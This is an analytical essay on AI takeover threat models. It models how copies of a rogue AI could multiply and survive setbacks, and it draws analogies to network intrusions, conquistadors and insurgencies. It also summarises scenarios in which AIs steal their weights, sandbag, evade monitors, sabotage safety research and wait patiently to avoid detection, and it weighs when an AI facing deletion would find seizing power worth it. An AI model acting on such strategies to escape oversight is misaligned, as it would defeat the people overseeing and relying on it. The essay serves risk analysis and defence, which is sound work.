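*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) divides part of this process into two loops. In the first, an agent's income pays its running costs, and in the second, the agent buys a copy of itself whenever it has saved enough. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If such an agent cost $150 a week to run and a copy cost $200 to set up, it could afford a copy every four weeks. If every copy did equally well, there would be about a thousand after 40 weeks. But if competition between the blogs cut each copy's income to $100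 a week, every copy would lose money and the population would shrink.

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that once the first human-level AI is trained, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. To overpower humanity, they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where people couldn't easily shut them down. A human ally might rent it for them so that it looked like an ordinary business.

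These copies would start on the developer's own computers, so they would already have what an escaped AI would need to acquire. Having so many copies might also be less useful than it sounds. A response to the essay, *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year or find broad uses for them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects developers to have enough hardware by about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, but notes that how quickly the physical world responds may limit them.

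Growth may also require a minimum number of copies. Ecologists have found that some animal populations die out below a certain density because the animals can't find mates or defend themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a similar threshold for AI agents. For example, a single copy might struggle to earn money, maintain its software and watch for investigators all at once, while a hundred copies could specialize.

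Above that threshold, a population of copies could become harder to stop without any of them planning it. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, copies that earn more or hide better would replace the others. But copies selected for survival might gradually stop pursuing the original AI's plan, or start competing with one another.

### Gains that survive a setback

Footholds can build on one another only if the AI keeps them after a setback. If investigators seize a server, the AI loses the copies running on it, but copies elsewhere may still have what the lost ones learned.

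The table shows how much this matters for an AI that needs ten steps, has unlimited time, succeeds on half its tries and fails fatally on one in a hundred.

| What the AI loses in a setback | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| Only time | 0.82 |
| Its latest foothold | 0.45 |
| All its footholds | 0.05 |

The risk on each try is the same in every row, but an AI that loses ground needs more tries to regain it. If a setback wipes out all its footholds, it needs ten consecutive successes, which would take about 2,000 tries on average if nothing ended the attempt first.

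Defenders can make a takeover much less likely without identifying the AI. A company that regularly replaces its passwords and reinstalls the software on its machines may remove footholds that nobody knew about.

### When the odds change from step to step

In the retry model, an AI's chance of eventually passing a step depends on r, the ratio of fatal failures to successes (f/s). That chance is 1/(1 + r). If r differs from step to step, the chance of completing the plan is

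P = 1 / [(1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × ... × (1 + rₙ)]

| Ratio of fatal failures to successes | Chance of completing three steps | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Starts at 0.5 and halves with each step | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Stays at 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Starts at 0.01 and doubles with each step | 0.93 | 0.007 |

When the ratio halves with each step, the AI is slightly more likely to fail than succeed, and about nine in ten of its failures come in the first three steps. Adding a thousand steps after the tenth would lower its chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a skeptic who lists more steps would barely change that chance.

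When the ratio doubles with each success because the AI becomes more visible, the AI has about a 75% chance of completing the first five steps but less than a 1% chance of completing all ten. It might take its early successes as a reason to continue when it would do better to stop.

Both effects could occur in one attempt. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.5, halves at each step through the fifth, stays the same for the sixth, and then doubles at each step until it returns to 0.5 at the tenth and last. The AI would complete the plan 19% of the time. If it reached the second half, it would be as likely to fail there as it was in the first.

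Nobody has measured how this ratio would change during a takeover attempt. Computer intrusion and military conquest offer some evidence, since people have tried both many times.

### Repeated attempts on computer networks

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, researchers at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, divided a computer intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to taking the information or doing the damage. They called this sequence a kill chain, and their model became a standard in the security industry. They argued that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary".

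The paper is mainly about intruders who come back. It describes campaigns that last for years, in which the intruders try repeatedly and adjust to what happened last time. Breaking the chain stops one intrusion, which resembles the skeptic's argument, but it is only a setback for the intruders because they are usually free to try again.

Hutchins and colleagues put more weight on what defenders learn from each attempt. In March 2009, the same intruders tried to break into Lockheed Martin's network three times in three weeks. The third attempt used a software flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. It failed because the intruders had reused some earlier tools and equipment, which the defenders could now recognize.

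If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an intruder who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. But if the chance starts at 5% and defenders learn enough from each attempt to halve it for the next, the intruder's overall chance stays below 10%, however many attempts follow.

The defenders' advantage depends on intruders reusing parts of earlier attempts, which Hutchins and colleagues say intruders must do to keep costs down. An AI that could cheaply prepare new parts for each attempt would give defenders less to recognize. The 2009 case also comes from a well-funded company that noticed all three attempts. The paper mentions other intruders who took rocket designs from NASA and other government networks without being detected.

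An intrusion at one company can also help intruders enter another. In 2011, intruders broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID product helped other organizations check who was logging in. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that a few months later, Lockheed Martin found an intruder using a legitimate login in its network. This access made the hostile activity look normal, and the security team first took the intruder for a new member of the department. "We almost missed it," said the company's director of cybersecurity, though Lockheed Martin did stop the attack.

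Intruders can therefore use the access they gain to hide, while defenders learn to recognize the next attempt. Defenders only learn from the failed attempts they notice, which gives an AI another reason to care more about staying hidden than about succeeding every time.

### Three small armies

Military history offers more dramatic examples of small forces that grew. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, pointed to three conquests of the early sixteenth century:

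- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he captured the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. The Spaniards then ruled through him, and later through other members of the Inca elite.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and often with local help.

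Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology and more diplomatic skill than their opponents, but that neither advantage was overwhelming. They also knew little about the places they were invading and often fought among themselves. On this view, an AI might be able to take over without godlike powers if it could turn people against one another as well as Cortés did.

Cortés's campaign also shows how an attempt can survive a serious setback. In 1520, the people of the Aztec capital drove him out with heavy losses, and he no longer held the emperor hostage. But he kept his alliance with Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and regrouped there. Afonso likewise lost the port of Goa within months of taking it in 1510, but recaptured it before the end of the year.

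Historians object that this kind of account gives the Europeans too much credit. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on both sides before the final siege. The Inca empire had just been through a civil war and an epidemic when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. That is a fair reply, but Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted only ports rather than whole empires.

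The allies also had their own plans. The Tlaxcalans were using Cortés against an old enemy, just as he was using them. About 99% of the army that captured the Aztec capital was Indigenous, and many historians describe the war as largely a revolt against Aztec rule in which the Spaniards took part. Much of the surviving detail comes from the conquerors' letters and memoirs. As Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, these present the invasion as a just war and belittle the conquered people, so they are poor evidence of who was directing events.

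This objection weakens the claim that a small force can conquer an empire by being cleverer, but it is less reassuring about AI. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, yet the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and came to dominate them too. A government or company might likewise have sensible reasons to help an AI against a rival, without seeing how strong the AI would be afterwards.

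Kokotajlo also denies choosing only the successes, arguing that there were few comparable failures. One was the Florida expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who had lost to Cortés in 1520 while commanding the Spanish force sent to arrest him. About 300 men marched inland in 1528, and only four of them reached Spanish settlements in Mexico, eight years later. Narváez's men had similar weapons to Cortés's but found no empire to capture and no powerful allies. A small force's early gains therefore depend heavily on what is there for it to take.

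### What holds back a rising power

A growing AI would attract attention. More copies would need more servers, electricity and payments, all of which leave records, and more people would deal with the AI or its accomplices. This is the main reason to expect fatal failures to become more common relative to successes as the AI grows. But attention hurts the AI only if people see its growth as a threat.

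People who did see a threat might unite against it. According to a well-known theory in international relations, states ally against any power that threatens to dominate them, so no state can keep growing for long. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested this theory with case studies from outside modern Europe, including ancient China, India and the Middle East. They found repeated cases of one state coming to dominate the others.

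Alliances against a rising power can fail for several reasons. Each state would prefer others to do the fighting, and some join the rising power to share its gains. States may also disagree about which rival is the most dangerous, and the rising power can offer some of them separate deals. Conquest is easiest where each victory makes the victor stronger, as when an empire can tax and recruit the people it defeats.

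Modern Europe is the main evidence for the other side, since alliances there defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. Newcomers can also restore the balance of power, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Countries might unite more easily against an AI that threatened everyone than against a foreign king, because none of them could expect to share in its rule. But people would first have to agree that it was a threat.

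How much a delay matters depends on how fast the AI is growing. Suppose an AI has 1% of the resources of the people opposing it, and doubles that percentage every month. If they take three months to organize, it will have 8%. If they take seven, it will have more than they do. If it doubled only every two and a half years, a seven-month delay would leave it with less than 1.2%.

Defenders could also use AI systems that earn money and improve. If a rogue AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and both sides double theirs every month, it will still have a thousandth as much after a year. To catch up, it has to grow faster than they do. If it doubled its resources every month and the defenders doubled theirs every two months, it would catch up in about 20 months.

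Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between many AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs worked together against people. Kokotajlo adds that the conquistadors won despite being divided. These are good reasons for defenders not to rely entirely on AI, but both depend on the AIs wanting other AIs to win more than they want the people they work for to win.

Physical production would slow the AI down as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that a new power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build. In one of its examples, automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built new factories. Only three-quarters do, while the rest make other goods, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

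The early stages would probably be slowest, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Growth could be much faster later. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of several people could pay for itself in less than six months, and they think the number of robots could double within months. Ten doublings would take 25 years at the factories' pace of one every two and a half years, but only five years if each took six months.

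An AI that needed its own industry would need years of slow, visible growth to build it, unless people were already building the factories for it. An AI that needed only software and human allies could avoid much of this delay.

### Why the first steps matter most

Rebel groups resemble a takeover attempt more closely than conquering armies do, because they start in secret and a state that finds them can easily destroy them. The political scientist Janet Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), studied all 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986. Twelve failed to hold a base in the country for more than a month or two. The other four became serious threats, and one, the Lord's Resistance Army, survived for more than two decades.

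Lewis found that the groups began similarly, with few members and weapons. Their survival depended mostly on whether local people told the government who and where they were. Later, the groups that survived had their own informant networks and could punish people who talked, so secrecy became easier to maintain.

This is close to the model in which the risk falls with each step, but growth didn't make the later steps safe. None of the four groups overthrew the government, and by 2005 the last of them had fled the country. Still, a small group could sometimes win, since the president they were fighting had taken power in 1986 as the leader of a rebel army.

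Early failures are also easy to miss. Only seven of the 16 Ugandan groups appear in one of the most detailed databases on armed conflict. According to a review of the book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the same database includes only 32% of the 83 groups that Lewis counted across central and eastern Africa. Anyone who judged rebellions by the groups in the database would greatly overestimate a new group's chance of survival, and judging AI takeovers by the story of Cortés would lead to the same kind of error.

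If each gain makes the next step easier, an AI attempting a takeover faces most of its risk of failure at the start, when it has little money, few copies and nowhere to hide. Efforts to stop it would be most effective then, but that is also when its actions would look least like a takeover attempt.

An AI might not have to take those first steps itself. Companies already give AI systems money to spend, computers to run on and access to other people's accounts. In the model where the ratio starts at 0.5 and halves with each step, an AI that has to gain all ten footholds itself succeeds 42% of the time. If people give it the first three, its chance rises to 89%.

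## Do one-shot takeover scenarios hide long preparations?

A takeover can end in a single act and still depend on many things already being in place. Three well-known scenarios end suddenly: an example Yudkowsky has often used, the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, and one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In all three, the final act requires much preparation, but people do some of it for the AI.

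### Three sudden endings

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives the shortest example. An AI with internet access designs microscopic machines and orders the ingredients from commercial suppliers. It then pays or persuades someone to combine them, without that person knowing they are dealing with an AI. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at once.

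The AI makes a few purchases and needs one unwitting helper, so there is little to notice. Most of the difficulty is in the design. Nobody has built such machines, and the AI would have to get them right with very little practice because, as *AGI Ruin* itself points out, learning from a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive. Yudkowsky relies on engineering studies that suggest the machines are physically possible, which is much weaker than evidence that a design would work on the first few tries. Each failed try would also make the plan longer.

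Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as a lower bound on what an AI could do, because a smarter mind might think of something better. Nintil's 2022 essay *Set Sail For Fail?* objects that many people dismiss the risk because the scenarios depend on inventions like this. The essay assumes an AI without nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, and argues that it would still be dangerous if it had great speed, memory and planning ability. Such an AI is easier to believe in, but its plan would be longer, because it would have to hire, trick or threaten people and eventually would probably have to build robots.

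The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers several years. According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, a company called Galvanic tests a new AI, Sable, by running it overnight on 200,000 processors to solve mathematical problems. Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the night that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognize thoughts of escape. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It also shapes its reasoning so that Galvanic's next round of training will make later copies follow its plan.

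Galvanic's corporate customers then install those copies. The copies steal the model's weights, set up a secret copy on 2,000 processors, and spend months raising money, recruiting helpers, gaining access to laboratories and sabotaging rival AI projects. Sable then causes a pandemic. It still needs people to run power stations and factories, so it designs treatments that keep most of them alive and uses robots to replace the workers who die. It becomes superintelligent only after three years, and about a week later it has microscopic factories of its own.

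*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. The story could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, then skipped from the first night to superintelligence, with no thefts, accomplices or pandemic. But Sable would still have needed equipment for its first experiments, and someone to keep its computers running until the new factories worked.

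Sable also starts with abilities that models lacked when the book came out, such as a humanlike long-term memory and a way of combining the thoughts of all 200,000 processors. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how a video version dropped these abilities. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of existing models. The plot therefore doesn't seem to depend on the dropped abilities, though a coherent story is not evidence that each step would work.

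In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. In 2028 the United States and China build robot factories in special economic zones that their AIs manage. The following year, the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge their aims in a joint successor. In mid-2030 this successor decides that people are in the way and kills them with biological weapons.

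The attack in the scenario is sudden, but people probably could not have kept control after December 2027, two and a half years before anyone dies in the attack. If takeover means lasting control over humanity's future, the AI has already taken over by the time it attacks, mostly through a series of promotions.

| What the AI needs | Nanotechnology example | Sable | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
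| Capabilities | Engineering far beyond anything people have done, with little practice | Hacking, fraud, persuasion and biology; superintelligence only at the end | Superhuman AI research, then superintelligence in every field |
| Access | The internet and a way to pay | Customers' networks and a secret set of processors | Its developer's computers, then government and the military |
| Materials | Commercial laboratory products | Money, laboratories and robots | Factories making a million robots a month |
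| Human help | One person who doesn't know the purpose | Many accomplices, then most of the surviving workforce | Officials, investors and construction workers |
| Secrecy | Until the machines have spread | About three years, with a visible pandemic | Almost three years, some of them under suspicion |
| Survival afterwards | The machines build what the AI needs | People stay alive until robots can replace them | A robot economy already exists |

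Yudkowsky's example needs the least time and help, but only because it assumes the greatest leap in ability. *AI 2027* gives its AI far more help and argues in its notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. A writer can always shorten a takeover plan by making the AI more capable, so a scenario with few steps is not necessarily more likely than one with many.

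### Does the final act have to kill everyone?

All three scenarios end with human extinction, which is harder to achieve than a takeover. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined how much harder in a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer summarizes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They studied whether an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate), but not whether it would try.

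In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. To make the whole planet too hot to live on, it would have to organize industrial production of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide without international monitors noticing. The researchers found that each route would be "immensely challenging" but could not rule out extinction.

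They also identified four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed

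They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, so extinction requires a plan that combines them all. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that an AI wouldn't be limited to three methods, and that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

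The Rotterdam example leaves out Germany's preparation. Germany had spent years building up its armed forces and had already invaded the Netherlands when it bombed the city. The Dutch surrendered because they expected more bombing and could not prevent it. If an AI without an army killed 1,150 people, governments would probably search for the AI instead of surrendering.

RAND's critics are right that a takeover requires less than extinction, though one commenter fairly replied that the study deliberately asked only about extinction and that the critics had not named a method it overlooked. The first item on RAND's list concerns the AI's goal, and the AI needs the fourth only if no humans are left to work for it. An AI seeking control would mainly need the second and third, and the physical systems could be power grids or police forces instead of weapons that might kill everyone.

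### Could an AI manage without people?

If an AI killed everyone today, it would lose the people who keep its computers running. All three scenarios avoid this problem. In the nanotechnology example, machines can supply whatever the AI needs. Sable keeps people alive until it can replace them, and the AI in *AI 2027* has a robot economy before it attacks.

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, and eventually mine raw materials, manufacture chips and build new power stations. Cotra thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, but might take over and stay in control while people still did some of the physical work.

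In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee argues that physical machines take much longer to spread than software does. Six years before the debate, Lee saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder to build, partly because nobody has matched the human hand's sense of touch, and they also break down. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, Lee expects that producing hundreds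 of millions of cheap, reliable robots will take 10 to 20 years.

Repairs could determine whether a robot workforce grows or shrinks. Suppose a robot works for seven days before it breaks down, and fixing it takes two days of another robot's work, including making spare parts. Repairs then use about 29% of the robots' working time, leaving the rest for other jobs. If each repair took eight days of work, the robots would break down faster than they could fix each other.

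Cotra doubts that robot bodies are the main obstacle and thinks better AI would make existing ones far more useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot, perhaps after someone fitted machines with bigger knobs. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip such robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky's example is similar, although Cotra's AI would first direct people and robots in laboratory research.

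Chip factories are a different problem because much of what their workers know isn't written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this work before then, because chips are so profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn by trial and error, doing the work badly at first.

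Existing chips might give an AI time to learn. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59% after five years and 12% after twenty. Electricity is more urgent, because power grids might collapse within days without people to run them. An AI that depended on those grids would then stop running, even if its chips still worked.

Some pessimists answer with a thought experiment. In it, everyone has died, but one AI as clever as a brilliant scientist is running on a computer with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more panels and computers from empty houses, repair each other, and build more robots from scavenged parts. To make chips, the AI could use slower methods that people find too expensive instead of copying today's chip industry, and fill enormous warehouses with machines to make up for their low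 output.

Skeptics who had emphasized AI's dependence on the power grid have accepted that an AI with its own electricity could probably rebuild, although slowly. But somebody has to put the robots, solar panels and chips in the right place before the act, and the robots have to be good enough to build more robots. Few robots were that good in late 2026. An AI that depended on the grid would do better to keep people working, as Sable does.

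Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the labor of tens of millions of people. As automation reduces that number, a takeover would require fewer willing or frightened helpers. An AI that needed ten million people would have to control whole societies, probably through their governments, but one that needed a thousand might find enough volunteers. Lee doubts that the number will fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything. Even if machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to do the rest, and the same is true at thousands of other sites.

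### Preparations that people carry out themselves

The pessimist's strongest answer to the skeptic's list is that people might complete most of the steps themselves. MIRI argues in *Takeover Not Required* that humans will give AI control of important parts of the economy "willingly and enthusiastically" because doing so pays. An AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would almost by definition be the best one, and people use the best available AI wherever it helps. It would therefore already be running many of the systems that the skeptic thinks it would have to seize.

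MIRI illustrates this with two investment firms that have equally good AIs. One firm checks the reasons for each recommended trade, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make many more trades and much more money. Competition would push other firms to stop checking too. This pressure is weaker where one mistake could ruin a company, because insurers, regulators and the company itself have reasons to pay for checks.

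Kokotajlo expects similar pressure to build robots. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes unskilled workers building factories while a superintelligence coaches them through their phones. He argues that the first country with a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages. In *AI 2027*, high wages attract displaced workers to the special economic zones, and investors put in trillions of dollars. The *AI 2027* team writes in a summary that wide deployment is easy for the AI to achieve because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

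An investigator who examined these steps one at a time would find contracts, building permits and satisfied customers. The AI could build the factories openly as long as people kept trusting it. Many of the steps would therefore carry almost no risk of detection, which is a serious problem for any argument that multiplies that risk across a long list of takeover steps. *AGI Ruin* allows for the same possibility, since its list of dangerous situations begins with an AI that people have "explicitly authorized" to build nanotechnology.

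People could still take back the control they had given an AI, but MIRI doubts they would. It points to Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would be costly and dangerous, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute if they wished. Switching off an AI that ran much of the economy would cost far more than the blackout would have.

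The 1931 electricity example shows how hard it is to stop something everyone relies on, but nobody then believed that electricity was trying to harm them. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop its most valuable work when it has a specific reason. Those pauses affected training and research inside one company, whereas MIRI is concerned with systems that hospitals, banks and governments have come to depend on.

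Permission also exposes an AI to more scrutiny, because each new role lets another organization test it, record its behavior and compare it with rivals. A bank might use one company's AI to check another's. In *AI 2027*, the AIs meant to monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or working with it, so these checks fail together. Handing over authority is much more dangerous if people rely on one AI, or on several that cooperate, than if they divide it among AIs that would report one another.

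### What people had supplied by 2026

People have already given AI much of the digital access these scenarios require. MIRI recalls that ten years ago, safety researchers debated how strictly companies would isolate a dangerous AI, and assumed nobody would simply connect it to the internet. Companies now routinely let models run code and use online tools, and customers connect the models to their own databases. An AI in Sable's position would need to steal less access than those researchers expected.

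Robots are much further behind. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares this figure, which was up nearly 300% in a year, with another research firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Manufacturers were still testing the robots on factory lines.

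In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The 2026 counts of 22,000 and 40,000 equal roughly 4,000 to 7,000 a month, so people had built very little of that robot workforce by 2026, and production would have to rise at least 140-fold. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would reach a million a month in about 2030. These figures don't rule out the scenario's date, because its robots need not all be humanoid and a superintelligence runs its factories.

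The scenario's AI milestones have also slipped, though by less. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, later reported that his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The scenario reaches the comparable milestone in March 2027.

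Gaining military authority may take even longer. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher quoted in the Irish Examiner article, points out that having a superintelligent computer for military work doesn't mean a government can fit it into twenty years of existing strategy documents. In *AI 2027*, fear of China's new weapons overcomes this delay within months. That could happen in a real crisis, but it assumes a lot about how governments would behave.

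### What the AI would still have to hide

Even an AI that received a lot of help would have to do some things in secret. In the three scenarios, these secret steps are different from the conditions that people supply.

| Scenario | What the AI must do covertly | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology example | Design the machines, conceal their purpose from a helper, release them | The internet, commercial laboratories, perhaps permission |
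| Sable | Influence its own training, steal its weights, run a secret copy, tamper with its successor, sabotage rivals, cause a pandemic | A huge computing run, customers who install it, robot factories, and computing power during the pandemic |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Sabotage safety research, give its successor the wrong aims, defeat the monitors, make a deal with a rival AI, prepare the attack | Computers, political influence, a military role, factories, robots and land |

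A failure in the middle column could expose the AI. If people fail to supply something in the last column, the AI may only have to wait, or it may never attack. Suppose a plan has ten requirements and the AI must meet them all in secret, with one fatal failure for every five successes. In the retry model, it would complete the plan 16% of the time. If people supplied seven of the ten and the AI had to meet only three in secret, it would succeed 58% of the time.

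The conditions still matter in a forecast of whether a takeover will ever happen. If a scenario needs five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is only 33%. The conditions probably aren't independent, because the same competition between companies and countries would produce most of them. Nintil's essay gives an extreme example of what happens without these conditions. An AI in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London would be severely limited, however intelligent it was.

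People can decide whether to supply these conditions without first proving that an AI is hostile. A government could refuse to let one AI run both its weapons and its factories, just as many organizations don't let the same employee approve and make a payment. In *AI 2027*, the committee that votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 has only circumstantial evidence against it. Agent-4 gets robot factories, a military role and a finished successor only after that vote.

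## Can an AI afford to wait until one act would be enough?

In *AI 2027*, the AI gains a great deal by waiting, because people keep giving it what it needs. The pessimist generalizes this strategy in the second reply, arguing that an AI could behave well until success was nearly certain. A patient AI wouldn't make the failed attempts that skeptics expect to see before a successful one.

If a hostile AI could wait, a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that a new AI is harmless, a 20% chance that it is hostile but patient, and a 10% chance that it is hostile and impatient. If an impatient AI would certainly attempt something within a year, a quiet year rules out an impatient AI. The chance that the AI is harmless rises to 78%, but the chance that it is hostile and patient also rises, to 22%.

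The argument assumes that a hostile AI would gain more by waiting than by acting early, and that it would still exist, with the same aims, when its chance came.

### When is seizing power worth it?

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compared an AI's best way of seizing power with the best thing it could do instead. Five things affect the choice:

- the chance of success
- ambition, or how much the AI values the power it would gain
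- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- satisfaction, or how good its best alternative is

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system, with about an even chance of getting away with $10 million. But she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name, while she could keep her job by doing nothing.

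The comparison can be written as a rough formula, although Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI would calculate this precisely. With p for the chance of success, seizing power is worthwhile if

p × ambition − inhibition − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose the employee values the money at 100 and her job at 15, and counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 20 and failure as a loss of 60. At even odds, the expected value of trying to steal is zero, which is less than the value of her job, so she stays honest. She would need about a 60% chance of success before she tried. If she were about to lose her job anyway, she would need only a little over 50%. If she also thought that getting caught was no worse than losing the job, anything over 20% would be enough. An AI that expected its developers to delete it might be in a similar position.

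A decisive strategic advantage simplifies an AI's choice between takeover and its best alternative. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. In that case, the AI's aversion to failure hardly matters because failure is so unlikely, and its inhibitions matter much less because it can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. The choice then depends mainly on whether the AI would prefer control of the world to its best alternative, and even a slight preference could be enough.

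An AI that could easily take over might still have few ways to do it. For example, its only sure route might require a lie that it is unwilling to tell. Carlsmith suggests that developers might block most of an AI's routes if they could reliably give it strong inhibitions against lying, manipulation and hacking. He also thinks that writing on AI risk, including his own 2021 report, has paid too little attention to AIs without an overwhelming advantage. These AIs have to decide whether to wait, because attacking later may be their best alternative to attacking now.

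### One AI or many?

An AI might wait for an advantage of its own or for one it would share with others. Carlsmith's distinctions give four kinds of decisive advantage, which have different implications for waiting.

| Who could take over | What waiting involves |
|---|---|
| One AI alone | It can choose its moment and has no accomplices to betray it |
| Several AIs that coordinate | They need compatible aims, a way to communicate and trust in one another |
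| Several AIs that act without coordinating, within a short period | They have no conspiracy to hide, but something has to make them act at about the same time |
| Several AIs that act without coordinating, over a long period | They need no common moment, but people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

The standard argument for waiting imagines a single AI. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not certain, that the first superintelligent AI would have this kind of advantage if progress were very fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could have used them to improve security and monitoring. Rival companies might also have AIs that were almost as capable.

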